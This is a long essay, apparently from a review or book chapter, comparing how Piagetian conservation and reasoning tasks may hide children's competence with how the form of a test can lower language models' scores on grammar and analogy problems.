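Dockrell, Neilson and Campbell (1980), in *Conservation Accidents Revisited*, replicated the result and then repeated the experiment with stricter controls. Children succeeded less often overall, but they still did better in the accidental condition than in the intentional one. Loose procedure may therefore explain some of the original successes, but not the difference between the conditions.

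Light, Buckingham and Robbins (1979) gave the two length problems to 60 children aged four to six, following the original procedure exactly. They also saw a weakness in it, because the children played along with the story about the teddy but could see that the experimenter was moving it. Light and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the change had a practical reason. Two children were about to race to place pasta shells on a grid, and each had to start with the same amount. After the children agreed that the amounts were equal, the experimenter noticed that one container had a dangerously sharp edge and poured its contents into a container of a different shape. The experimenter then asked whether the amounts were the same, which mattered because the game had to be fair.

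Bovet, Parrat-Dayan and Deshusses-Addor (1981) played the same game with sweets, then put the sweets back in the two containers and asked the question again. JoVE's *Piaget's Conservation Task and the Influence of Task Demands*, a video demonstration by two University of Louisville laboratories, used the teddy again. Each of its 20 children, aged four to six, took part in only one condition, so an earlier condition could not affect the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in these experiments. The figures for all but the last experiment come from Cara.

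| Experiment | What the child judged | Deliberate change | Accidental or practical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGarrigle and Donaldson | Equal rows of counters | 41 | 68 |
| Light and colleagues, teddy | Length | 17.5 | about 30 |
| Light and colleagues, game | Amount of pasta | 5 | 70 |
| Bovet and colleagues, game | Amount of sweets | 25 | 81 |
| JoVE | Number and length | 12 | 62 |

The gap is always in the same direction, but its size ranges from about 12 to 65 points. The teddy seems to have helped much less in Light and colleagues' experiment than in the original. Set size may also matter. McGarrigle and Donaldson used only four counters in each row, which many young children can count. Cara notes that two research groups, including Dockrell's, also found the effect with seven counters, while Moore and Frye (1986) found no significant difference with seven.

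Individual children's results are more informative than the averages. In Light and colleagues' length experiment, about 66 per cent of the children failed in both conditions, 17 per cent passed in both and 17 per cent passed only with the teddy. Just two children passed only when the experimenter made the change on purpose. In the experiment with sweets, 56 per cent passed only during the game and no child passed only outside it. By contrast, when Faghih and colleagues reworded obscure factual questions for GPT-4.1, the model lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

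Random guessing would have produced changes in both directions, but the children's answers changed in only one, so guessing cannot explain the results. The children may have had an ability that the original question concealed, but the new framings could also have produced the change by encouraging them to say "the same". Later experiments found that children sometimes gave that answer under the new framings even when it was wrong.

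A defender of early competence can say that something else, such as poor memory, wandering attention or weak counting, held back the children who failed in both conditions, and psychologists proposed all of these. Larsen (1977), whom Cara quotes, objected that this argument can never be refuted, because every experiment involves other factors that could explain a failure. The objection has less force against McGarrigle and Donaldson, who named a particular obstacle and predicted what would happen when they removed it. But their explanation covers only the children who improved, and gives no reason to think that the others had the concept too.

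### Asking once instead of twice

Repeating the question may be another obstacle. In the standard task, the child says that the rows are equal and then hears the same question again a few moments later. Adults often repeat a question when they don't like the answer. *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?* (Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac, 2012) gives the example of a parent who asks a child twice whether he has washed his hands. The child learns that the repeated question is a hint to change his answer.

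In *The Potency of Context in Children's Cognition*, Rose and Blank (1974) removed the opening question. The children saw the objects before and after the change, but the experimenter asked about them only afterwards. Six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly in this version than in the standard one.

*Asking Only One Question in the Conservation Experiment* (Samuel and Bryant, 1984) reports a larger version of the comparison. ShortCutsTV's teaching sheet *Samuel & Bryant (1984)* summarises the design. Samuel and Bryant divided 252 children, aged about five to eight, into four age groups and split each group between three conditions. In the standard condition, the experimenter asked the question before and after changing the materials. In the one-question condition, the child watched the change and heard only the final question. In the control condition, called the fixed array, the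 child saw only the final arrangement. The materials were clay-like cylinders that the experimenter squashed, rows of counters, and liquid poured into glasses of different shapes.

Children who were asked only the final question did better than the control group, which saw only the final arrangement. If they had all ignored the original arrangement and simply judged the objects on the table, they would have done no better than the control group. At least some of them must therefore have used what they had seen, namely that two equal quantities had only changed their appearance, which is close to what conservation requires.

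The one-question group also did better than the standard group at most ages and with most materials. Samuel and Bryant concluded that repeating the question leads children who understand conservation to give the wrong answer. But older children did better than younger ones on all the tasks, and the number problems were easier than those about mass and volume. If repetition had been the only obstacle, younger children who were asked once should have done as well as older ones. They still did much worse, which leaves room for other explanations, including Piaget's.

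### Doubts about the repeated question

Later researchers accepted that asking once can help but disagreed about why. According to ShortCutsTV, Porpodas (1987) argued that the extra question interferes with memory, because the child has to remember the original quantities while they are changed and more talk makes that harder. Gelman cites an earlier experiment by Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan that gives some support to this kind of explanation. It suggested that children fail with liquids partly because they forget how the amounts compared at the start. On this view, the standard task still carries an auxiliary demand, but it is a demand on memory, unrelated to guessing what the adult wants to hear.

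Baucal and Stepanović (2006), in *Conservation or conversation*, reanalysed the earlier studies and devised a more direct test. They poured the liquid into a glass of the same shape, so that it looked the same, and then repeated the question. A child who changes her answer on this task cannot have been misled by the height of the liquid. They expected children to respond as they did on the standard task, but the children did not, and the experiment could not settle whether repeating the question caused children's failures.

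Baucal and colleagues later gave both tasks to 104 Serbian schoolchildren aged seven and eight. On the modified task, 58 of them agreed that the amounts were equal and then said that they were now different, although they could see no difference. This is evidence that something in the conversation can lead children to abandon a correct answer.

That explanation does not account for all the results. Of the 58 children misled by repetition even when nothing looked different, 11 passed the standard task, even though it also asks the same question twice. Of the 46 who kept their answer on the modified task, where the liquid looked the same, 28 failed the standard one, where it stood higher in a narrower glass. Piaget would have predicted these 28 failures.

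However, children may interpret the repeated question differently in the two tasks. Baucal and colleagues suggest that repeating a question after a change that makes no visible difference is odd, and may make the child wonder what was wrong with her answer. Repeating it after pouring the liquid into a different glass seems more natural. The modified task may therefore exaggerate the effect of repetition. If so, the 58 changed answers are weak evidence of how often repetition misleads children on the standard task.

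The order of the tasks mattered here as well. Among children who started with the modified task, 34 of 50 changed their answer on it, compared with 24 of 54 among those who had done the standard task first. When the modified task came first, 85 per cent of the children who changed their answer on it went on to fail the standard task, compared with 56 per cent of those who kept it. When the standard task came first, there was no significant link between changing an answer on the modified task and failing the standard one. Being asked twice early on for no clear reason apparently affected how the children understood what followed.

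Baucal and colleagues also recorded pairs of children working on the tasks together. In one exchange, an eight-year-old girl said that the juice in two glasses was now the same as the experimenter was repeating the question. Her partner agreed with her original answer, but she reversed it, pointed to a tiny difference in level and persuaded him. One conversation cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a repeated question can lead a child to look for a difference she had been willing to ignore.

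Hearing other children discuss a problem can also remove a child's errors. Gelman describes an experiment by Botvin and Murray with first-grade children who had failed several conservation tasks. Some discussed the problems with children who had passed, and others only watched the start of the discussion, in which the children gave conflicting answers. Both groups improved dramatically, and the improvement extended to number and amount, although the opening questions had been about mass and weight. Gelman argues that such a brief experience could hardly have created the concept from nothing, so the children must already have known something about quantity.

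Hearing the right answer may have taught the children what to say, much as a background passage containing the answer can help BERT, but their explanations make simple copying unlikely. The newly successful children mostly said that nobody had added or taken anything away, or that the change didn't matter. The children they had listened to more often said that the change could be reversed or that one dimension made up for another. The newly successful children may still not have fully grasped conservation beforehand, and Gelman thought the evidence from tasks closely modelled on Piaget's was shaky. She relied more on tasks that measured children's reactions to surprising changes in small sets.

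### Flowers, roses and sleeping cows

Piaget drew a similar conclusion from questions about classes. An experimenter shows a child a picture of six roses and two daisies and asks, "Are there more flowers or more roses?" Preschoolers typically say there are more roses. Piaget took this as a sign that they cannot think about a whole class and one of its parts at the same time, so they compare the roses with the daisies instead. Gelman and Baillargeon report that children do not truly understand the principle, known as class inclusion, until they are nine or ten, well after most conserve number.

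A question that compares a group with part of itself is strange, since people seldom make that comparison. *Children's Minds* (Donaldson, 1978) describes an experiment in which McGarrigle laid four toy cows, three black and one white, on their sides as if asleep. He asked the question in its standard form, "Are there more black cows or more cows?", and with one word added, "Are there more black cows or more sleeping cows?" Since all the cows were asleep, the correct comparison was three against four in both cases.

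Donaldson reports 25 per cent correct answers to the standard question and 48 per cent when "sleeping" was added. Seng's 1984 review, *Role of Task-related Factors in Assessing Young Children's Logical Ability*, gives the second figure as 43 per cent, but the improvement is large either way. The extra word probably helped by giving the whole group its own description. A child who hears "black cows or cows" may assume that the adult means the black cows and the other cows, since that would be a sensible comparison, and "sleeping cows" makes that reading less likely.

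Other small changes had similar effects. Seng describes an experiment by Shipley (1979) in which children who had failed the question "Which is more, the lemons or the fruit?" often improved when asked about "only the lemons or all the fruit". Hodkin (1981) got more correct answers from children aged three to eight by adding the word "all", as in "more Smarties or more of all the candy". These rewordings are close to true paraphrases because they spell out the meaning the standard question was supposed to have without giving away the answer.

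An experiment by Wilkinson (1976) produced a bigger improvement but is harder to interpret. Wilkinson showed children a drawing of three adults who each had a chair. Two of them, both women, also had a picnic basket. Children were right 23 per cent of the time when asked whether there were more mothers or more grown-ups, and 60 per cent of the time when asked whether there were more grown-ups with a picnic basket or more grown-ups with a chair. But as Seng points out, the children could have answered the second question by counting two baskets and three chairs. Baskets and chairs are separate groups of objects, so this method avoids comparing a class with one of its parts. The new wording may have removed an obstacle to that comparison or the need to make it.

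In its review of *Children's Minds*, Kirkus Reviews raised the same concern about Donaldson's evidence as a whole. Making a question less peculiar may also make it easier, and the reason some children still fail remains unexplained. In McGarrigle's experiment, more than half of the answers were wrong even when the cows were asleep. The objection is strongest where the new version lets children solve the problem a different way, as Wilkinson's did, and weaker for the change involving the word "all", because the child still has the same two groups to compare.

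Changing only the objects in a question can change the result. Carson and Abrahamson (1976) found that children did better when asked whether there were more horses or more animals than when asked the same question about flies or bees. Horses are more typical animals, so a child counting the animals is less likely to leave them out. A child who fails with bees may understand that a class includes its subclasses but be unsure whether a bee is an animal.

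### Adults who give the wrong answer

Winer, Craig and Weinbaum (1992) showed in *Adults' Failure on Misleading Weight-Conservation Tests* that adults also fail conservation questions if the wording is misleading enough. A misleading question might be whether a person weighs more when walking or when running. Both answers offered are wrong, but someone who trusts the questioner to be sensible will look for a reason to choose one.

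If people who understand conservation can fail a conservation question, Piaget's inference from failure to a lack of understanding doesn't hold as a general rule. The adults' errors don't show how often the inference is wrong for five-year-olds, because the standard task is less misleading than the question the adults were asked. McGarrigle and Donaldson's question offered the answer "both the same", and many children still rejected it. Some adults may also confuse their weight with the force with which their feet hit the ground, in which case their errors partly reflect a gap in knowledge.

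When an adult gets a conservation question wrong, it is reasonable to blame the question because there is usually plenty of other evidence that the adult understands conservation. Few adults think they can get more coins by spreading them across a table, and most can explain why not. For a young child, that independent evidence is disputed. The adult results therefore show that a child could understand conservation and still answer wrongly, but they don't make this likely in any particular case.

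The experiments with changed framings allow a rough estimate of how often Piaget was right to infer that a child who failed did not understand conservation. Let s be the share of children who pass the standard version and c the share who pass the friendlier one. Assume that all children who understand conservation pass the friendlier version, and that children who don't understand it fail both. The share of children failing the standard version who don't understand conservation is then (1 − c)/(1 − s).

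For the equal rows in McGarrigle and Donaldson's experiment, using only each child's first condition, this gives 0.20/0.65, which means Piaget would have been right about some 31 per cent of the failing children. The figure is about 25 per cent for Bovet and colleagues' experiment with sweets and about 80 per cent for Light and colleagues' length problems.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that every correct answer in the friendlier version came from understanding. If a quarter of the children who succeeded with the teddy in their first condition did so without understanding conservation, the share who understood it would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The share of standard failures that reflected a lack of understanding would double, from 31 to 62 per cent.

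## Children's correct answers that did not show understanding

In the friendlier conservation experiments, such as the naughty teddy and the pasta game, the quantity never changed, so "the same" was always the correct answer. Critics replied that some of these framings make "the same" the natural answer whether or not the child understands why it is true.

In the pasta game, for example, the adult gives a practical reason for changing the container, which implies that the swap was a nuisance and that the game can now go ahead. A child who doesn't know whether a container's shape affects the amount could agree that the amounts are the same, out of politeness or because she wants to play. McGarrigle and Donaldson argued that an adult who deliberately lengthens a row hints that something has changed. By the same reasoning, an adult who treats a change as an accident hints that nothing important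 has changed. A bias towards "the same" would also explain why the friendlier framings rarely turned correct answers into wrong ones.

### Trials in which the quantity changes

An experimenter can separate understanding from bias by adding trials that look much like the others but in which the quantity does change, so "the same" is the wrong answer. The table gives invented figures for 100 children under each framing.

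| Framing | Say "same" when the quantity is unchanged | Say "same" when it has changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44 | 14 | 30 |
| Friendlier, if it removes an obstacle | 68 | 8 | 60 |
| Friendlier, if it encourages "same" | 68 | 38 | 30 |

Suppose a share u of the children understand and answer both kinds of trial correctly, while the rest say "same" with probability b whether or not the quantity has changed. The share saying "same" is then u + (1 − u)b when the quantity is unchanged and (1 − u)b when it has changed, so the difference is u. Of 100 children given the standard framing, 30 understand and 14 of the other 70 say "same" anyway. If the friendlier framing removes an obstacle, 60 children can show that they understand, and 8 of the other 40 say "same" anyway. If it only encourages "same", the number who understand is still 30, but 38 of the other 70 now give that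 answer. An experiment without changed trials would find 68 correct answers in both cases.

The subtraction fails if children who don't understand can get the changed trials right some other way. If the experimenter adds a counter to the end of a row, the row gets longer, so a child who judges by length will correctly say it has more. Spreading the row out and taking a counter away is a better test, because a child who judges by length will wrongly say the row has more, and a child biased toward saying "the same" will also be wrong. A child can still get this trial right by ignoring the change and counting the counters at the end, which is easy when there are only four.

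Children also need to know the words "more" and "less" to answer the changed trials. This is probably a minor obstacle, since Gelman cites an experiment by Holland and Palermo in which four- and five-year-olds learned to use both words correctly with little difficulty, and learning them was unrelated to whether a child could conserve.

Paul Light, whose team had designed the game with pasta shells, later tested its framing for this weakness. In *Conservation or Conversation?* (1983), Light and Gilmour used toy fields surrounded by fences. Rearranging a fence keeps its length the same but can change the area inside. Eight equal pieces enclose four squares of grass when arranged two by two, but only three when arranged three by one. When the rearrangement seemed incidental to some other purpose, children were more likely to say, wrongly, that the amount of grass was the same. The framing that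 had helped children recognise that a quantity was unchanged also led them to say so when it had changed.

Some of the children may have said "the same" because they believed, as people often do, that fences of equal length must enclose equal areas. But this belief would have led to the same mistake whatever the reason for moving the fence, so it cannot explain why the mistake became more common when the change seemed incidental.

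Moore and Frye (1986) ran changed trials, in which a counter was added or removed and the child only had to notice this. When the teddy made the change, children did worse than when the experimenter made it openly, and tended to say that the number was still the same. Moore and Frye concluded that the teddy distracts children from what happens to the counters. A distracted child who remembers that the rows were equal will say "the same" and be right on every ordinary trial, without having reasoned about the effect of spreading the counters out. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for the games with pasta and sweets, which had no teddy and required the children to attend to the containers. In those games, the adult's practical reason more likely suggested the answer.

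In the pasta game, giving a practical reason for changing the container raised correct answers from 5 to 70 per cent. Under the assumptions behind the table, at most 5 per cent of the children showed understanding in the deliberate version. If the whole rise came from a bias towards saying "the same", at least 65 per cent would have to give that answer in the game even when the amount had really changed. The same calculation for the teddy and equal rows, using each child's first condition, gives at least 45 per cent. These error rates are high for changes that a child could see. It therefore seems likely that the friendlier framings revealed some understanding but also produced some false successes, and that the rise in correct answers overstates how much understanding the standard task had concealed.

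### Two-year-olds and the experimenter's expectations

In *Cognitive Capacity of Very Young Children* (1967), Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever showed children two rows of four objects, either clay pellets or sweets, then added two objects to one row and squeezed it together so that it was shorter than the other. With pellets, the experimenter asked which row had more, and with sweets, the child chose a row to eat. Children aged about two and a half to three mostly picked the row of six. Children from then up to about four and a half mostly picked the longer row of four, and older children were usually right again. Mehler and Bever concluded that very young children have the logical capacity that Piaget denied them, then temporarily lose the use of it as they start to rely on length.

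Piaget objected the following year that the experiment did not test conservation, because the number of objects had changed. A child could succeed by comparing the two final rows, without understanding that rearranging a row doesn't change the number of objects in it. He also suggested that the youngest children were responding to how crowded the objects were. The more crowded row always had more objects, so a child who chose by crowding would get every answer right. Mehler and Bever's experiment lacked trials in which the quantity stayed the same, whereas the friendlier conservation tasks lacked trials in which it changed.

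The result also proved hard to repeat. *Early Number "Conservation" and Experimenter Expectancy* (Hunt, 1975) repeated the experiment with twelve experimenters instead of one or two. Hunt led half of them to expect results that supported Mehler and Bever and the other half to expect the opposite. They tested 168 children in seven age groups, from two years four months to four years seven months, and gave each child four trials with Smarties or Plasticine pellets. The youngest children's scores gave little support to the original finding, and the experimenters' expectations had a significant effect. According to Gelman, the experimenters told that two-year-olds would do well came closest to reproducing the original result.

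The experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results in two ways. An experimenter who hopes for a particular answer may look towards one row or pause after a wrong choice, which can lead a child to answer correctly without having the competence being tested. She may also count an unclear response as an answer, such as when a two-year-old waves at both rows or grabs the nearest sweet. With only two rows to choose from, a child who picks at random is right half the time, so a little help is enough to make a group look competent.

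Hunt's result is also a reason for caution about the teddy experiments, because the experimenter who swept the teddy over the counters knew which condition the child was in and also asked the final question. A second experimenter who hadn't seen how the row was changed could ask the question instead. Children would probably find this odd, but equally so in both conditions.

Gelman took Hunt's finding seriously but still believed that young children understand something about number. Her evidence came from her laboratory's "magic" experiments, in which an adult secretly altered a small set of objects between looks. Sometimes the adult added or removed an object. At other times the adult lengthened or shortened the row, changed an object's colour or replaced an object. Children between two and a half and five noticed both kinds of change. They said that something must have been added or taken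 away when the number was different. If only the arrangement or the objects had changed, they said so and insisted that the number was the same.

These experiments include the trials missing from Mehler and Bever's study and the original teddy study. A child who always said "the same" would fail when an object had vanished, and a child who treated every visible change as a change in number would fail when the row had only become longer. An experimenter's expectations could produce this pattern only by pushing children towards different answers on different trials, which is possible but less likely to happen by accident. The child also didn't see an adult lengthen a row on purpose, so there was no deliberate act to misinterpret.

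The ability Gelman found was limited to sets of about two to five objects, and children mostly relied on counting them. They had great difficulty judging whether two sets were equal by matching their members one to one, the method Piaget's task encourages. Gelman concluded that young children must arrive at a specific number before they can reason about what would change it, and that older children no longer need to. On this view, a five-year-old who fails with ten checkers has part of the competence.

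### Inferring one length from two others

Piaget also held that young children cannot make transitive inferences, which combine two comparisons to reach a third. For example, if stick A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. In his test, the child sees A beside B and then B beside C, but never A beside C, and has to say whether A or C is longer. Children under about seven usually fail. In *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children* (1971), Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suggested that they fail because they forget the two comparisons they saw.

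A child can pass Piaget's version without inferring anything. A was the longer stick in its only pair and C was the shorter stick in its only pair, so a child who remembers A as "the long one" and C as "the short one" will answer correctly. Bryant and Trabasso therefore used five sticks of different colours, A to E, in descending order of length. They taught children aged four to six the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, then mixed the pairs until the children had learned them all. In the critical test, the children had to compare B with D. They had never seen these two together, and each had been the longer stick in one training pair and the shorter in another.

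The sticks stood in a box that hid their lower ends, with equal lengths showing above the top, so the children could tell them apart only by colour. During training the experimenter asked both "which is longer?" and "which is shorter?" During testing the experimenter gave no feedback on any of the ten possible pairs. Gelman reports that children chose correctly between B and D 78 to 92 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent.

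Success on BD was closely linked to how well a child remembered BC and CD, which supports the memory explanation. Suppose a child always makes the inference when she remembers both pairs and guesses when she doesn't. If she remembers both with probability r, she will be right on BD with probability r + (1 − r)/2. Scores of 78 to 92 per cent would then mean the children remembered both pairs 56 to 84 per cent of the time, which is plausible for four- to six-year-olds after long training.

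One could object that such long training taught the children the ability it was meant to uncover. Gelman points to a later experiment by Timmons and Smothergill with kindergarten children who did very poorly at arranging six items in order of length or brightness. The children practised saying whether pairs were the same or different, without being told whether they were right, and then arranged the items better. Practice without feedback could not have taught them the correct order, although it may have taught them to look more carefully.

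According to Gelman, De Boysson-Bardies and O'Regan thought that the five-stick version still allowed a shortcut. The child labels A "big" because it is always the longer stick, and E "little" because it is always the shorter one. B, C and D get no stable label because they are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. But the child has seen B next to the big stick and D next to the little one, and can use that to choose between them. Gelman called this account tortuous and reported that Harris and Bassett had tested it experimentally and found no evidence for it.

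Experiments on animals gave new support to the idea of a shortcut. McGonigle and Chalmers (*Are Monkeys Logical?*, 1977) trained squirrel monkeys on neighbouring pairs from a series of five coloured containers, and the monkeys then chose correctly between the second and the fourth. Von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues (*Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, 1991) obtained a similar result with pigeons. To explain it, the researchers proposed that some of the value of a rewarded item passes to the item shown with it.

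In a simplified calculation of how this could work, each item starts with a value equal to the share of its training trials on which choosing it was correct, which is 1 for A, 0 for E and 0.5 for B, C and D. Each item then gains a fifth of the average value of its neighbours. B's neighbours, A and C, average 0.75, so B rises to 0.65. D's neighbours, C and E, average 0.25, so D rises to only 0.55. An animal that always picks the item with the higher value will choose B over D, although it has never compared two relations or represented an order.

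Bryant and Trabasso asked both questions, which complicates this account for children. A child who learned only which colours usually earned approval would have no reason to favour B over D, because B was correct as often as D across the two questions. She would need separate values for "longer" and "shorter", which is possible but involves more than a general liking for one colour. The link with memory for BC and CD is less helpful than it appears, because a child who had learned little in training would have weak values as well as weak memories.

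Trabasso replied that children do form an order, and that adults solve the problem the same way. In the experiments Gelman summarises, both children and adults seemed to arrange the items in an imagined line and read off the answer, for height and weight and even for happiness and niceness. If that is right, the child draws no conclusion during the test, because she already combined the pairs while learning them. A strict Piagetian could say that reading an answer off a mental line is not logical inference, but would then have to accept that most adults don't solve the problem by logical inference either.

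Experiments can show whether a child or animal has formed such a line. Suppose a child learns that A is longer than B and B than C, and separately that D is longer than E and E than F. The middle items, B and E, have equal values. The experimenter then shows her, once, that C is longer than D. If she has two ordered lines, she can join them and conclude at once that B is longer than E. If she has only learned a value for each item, those values would change slowly. Treichler and Van Tilburg (1996) found that macaque monkeys could link separately learned lists in much this way, so an animal's success at a task does not prove that the task needs no inference.

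Bullock and Gelman used an even simpler test to distinguish the competence from a shortcut. They taught children as young as two and a half that a set of three objects was the "winner" and a set of one was the "loser". They then offered a set of three and a set of four. A child who had only learned to pick whatever had won before would choose the three. The children chose the four, so they must have learned something about the relation between the sets.

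### Judgements and explanations

Researchers who want to exclude false successes can also ask children to explain their answers. Muller Mirza, Baucal and colleagues state the usual Piagetian rule in *Nice designed experiment goes to the local community*. Under this rule, a child has reached the stage of logical thinking about quantity if and only if she says that the two glasses hold the same amount and gives a proper reason.

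Charles Brainerd rejected this rule in *Judgments and Explanations as Criteria for the Presence of Cognitive Structures* (1973) and argued that correct judgements are enough. In Piaget's own theory, the mental structures behind conservation don't consist of language. A child could therefore have them before being able to describe them, and requiring an explanation would also test verbal skill. The rule will therefore miss children who understand but can't yet explain why. Brainerd's criterion risks the opposite error of crediting children who said "the same" for some other reason.

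In a hypothetical group of 100 children, 40 understand conservation. All 40 say "the same", and so do 20 of the others, so judgements alone would credit 60 children with understanding, 20 of them wrongly. If 25 of the 40 can give an adequate reason, and 2 of the 20 repeat something they have heard an adult say, requiring an explanation would credit 27 children and miss 15 who understand. Relying on judgements alone will therefore tend to underestimate the age at which children can first understand conservation, and requiring explanations will tend to overestimate it. Adding trials in which the quantity changes would remove many of the 20 false successes without requiring children to explain their answers.

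McGarrigle and Donaldson had not asked children for reasons, to avoid influencing later answers. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie argued for asking children to justify their answers in *Justifying Conservation* (1983), a reply in the journal *Cognition*. A request for reasons can affect only the answers that come after it, so an experimenter could meet both concerns by asking for an explanation after the last problem, or by asking only half of the children and checking whether the others answered differently.

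Baucal and colleagues classed children as conservers if they said that the amounts were equal and justified it appropriately, and as non-conservers if they said that the amounts were unequal. A child who says "equal" but gives no good reason fits neither category. Such a child may have guessed, or may have what the psychologist Michael Siegal called implicit knowledge, which the child can use in familiar situations but cannot yet state or apply in unfamiliar ones.

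Explanations are themselves a product of conversation, as Muller Mirza and colleagues found at a school near Neuchâtel in Switzerland. They gave liquid problems to 35 children, most of them six or seven years old. Only four conserved, compared with about 40 per cent of children of similar age in an earlier study in Belgrade. To find out why, the team reviewed the video recordings. Some children had lowered their heads to the height of the glasses or measured the juice with their fingers. Fifteen had used the word "equality", a total of forty times, although the experimenter never said it. Their teachers explained that the class had recently been balancing scales in mathematics lessons. The children seem to have thought they were supposed to compare the levels.

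The questions meant to bring out the children's reasons made their answers harder to interpret. One boy, Loïc, pointed out a glass and said "this one is bigger". The experimenter asked whether there was more juice in it, and he agreed. When asked how he knew, he said that there was a bigger glass. His first remark may have been a true statement about the glass, which the experimenter turned into a false one about the juice, but the exchange looks like a typical failure with a typical wrong reason. The experimenters also kept saying "okay" and "let's continue", and the children apparently heard this as approval, since they went on giving the same reasons.

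When the team switched to a freer discussion, in which adult and child could sort out what the question meant, three of four children conserved. Four children are too few to establish a rate, and an adult who helps a child understand the question can easily help with the answer too. Piaget's interviewers could check for this with a counter-suggestion, in which the adult proposes the opposite view to see whether the child gives way. The strict procedure at Neuchâtel had left it out. A child who said "the same" only to please the adult should abandon that answer then, although a shy child who understands might too.

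A standard reason for saying that the amount of liquid is unchanged is compensation, the idea that the juice stands higher because the glass is narrower. Gelman and Baillargeon report that researchers had failed to confirm Piaget's prediction that children learn to compensate before they conserve, or at the same time. A child who cites compensation may therefore be giving a good reason that they didn't use to reach the answer.

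Instead of asking for reasons, researchers can check whether the child also passes other tests that should depend on the same concept. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a study by Hamel (1974) in which scores on various number tasks were fairly strongly correlated, at between 0.50 and 0.80. But Tuddenham (1971) found a statistically insignificant correlation of only 0.28 between putting objects in order and making transitive inferences. A high correlation is good evidence of a shared competence only if the tasks have different correct answers, because a child who always says "the same" will pass every task on which that is the right answer.

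## Model failures caused by the form of the test

Language models can fail a test because it requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists who suspected that conservation tasks hid what children understood looked for extra demands of this kind, such as having to work out why an adult was repeating a question. Many of the demands that make models fail are ones a human test-taker would hardly notice.

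### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that lowers a model's score without being part of the competence tested, and they distinguish three kinds. The task may make an extra demand, the model may have too little computation available before it answers, or another mechanism it has learned may interfere. The answer format alone can be an extra demand. A grammar test that presents two sentences and requires the reply "1" or "2" also tests whether the model can report a judgement in that form.

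A model's computation is limited because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through their layers. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more passes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones.

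Geiping and colleagues (2025) showed that extra computation can change a model's answer even when the model writes out no steps. Their model, Huginn-0125, can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test item, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With a few repetitions the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but with more it favoured "glow sticks". The sentence and the answer options stayed the same, so the extra computation must have caused the change.

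A model that needs extra steps to answer a question may not have had the answer until it worked it out. This hardly matters for a reasoning problem, where working out the answer is the competence being tested, but it matters more for facts. Extra steps may help a model retrieve the name of a capital city or make a better guess at it, but they cannot supply a name the model never learned.

Interference between mechanisms is harder to observe. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The model memorised particular sums and also developed a general method. Even after the general method was in place, the memorised answers worsened its results on new sums. Its score improved only when further training removed the memorised answers. GPT-4o's failure to complete a rhyme whose rule it could state may have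 a similar cause, but researchers would need separate evidence of a competing mechanism to establish that.

### Grammatical judgement and nested sentences

Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English. In the other, they directly compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences.

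A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

log P(sentence) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | earlier words)

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so those words add the same amount to both sums. The comparison depends on the probabilities the model assigns to "has" or "have" and to the "studied" that follows. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total.

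Comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking the model explicitly, across models of several sizes. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that the explicit question imposed an auxiliary demand. They count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. The second condition seems to hold here, because a young child can speak grammatically without being able to say which of two sentences is better English. It would not hold for a teacher choosing a model to mark essays, because the teacher needs a model that can give explicit judgements.

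Removing a demand can also make a test too easy. In "Every child has studied", the noun is next to the verb, so a model would pass if it had learned only that "child has" is more common than "child have". To prevent this shortcut, researchers put other nouns between the subject and the verb. In "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are barking", the verb "feeds" must agree with "boy" although "trees" is closer, and "are" must agree with "dogs", eight words earlier.

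Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

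The examples could have taught the models something, just as children could learn from hearing other children discuss a problem. A handful of sentences could hardly teach English agreement from scratch, but they might reveal a pattern in the answers, such as a run of plural verbs. Mixing singular and plural answers at random would guard against that. Lampinen's result is most convincing as a criticism of the original comparison. Only the people had practice to show them what the task was, so the experiment could not show that they were better at nested grammar.

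Both disputes concern old models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews growing evidence that language models learn hierarchical sentence structure, some of them from an amount of text comparable to what a child encounters. Current chatbots routinely correct ordinary agreement errors when asked to proofread, so explicit questions no longer cause them much trouble with simple sentences.

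### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

A dispute about analogies has been harder to resolve. In a letter-string problem, the solver sees one string change into another and applies the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being trained specifically for it.

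The obvious objection was that GPT-3 had seen many strings in alphabetical order. *Counterfactual tasks* address such objections by changing a familiar convention while keeping the reasoning the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term. Its examples included addition in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13. A model with a general method should do about as well under the new convention, provided it understands what has changed.

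Hodel and West applied this idea to letter strings in their *Response* (2023) to Webb's team. They gave GPT-3 a fictional alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k becomes x y l w in this alphabet, f z t n should become f z t j, because j follows n. GPT-3 did worse on their modified problems, some of which also moved the last letter two places instead of one.

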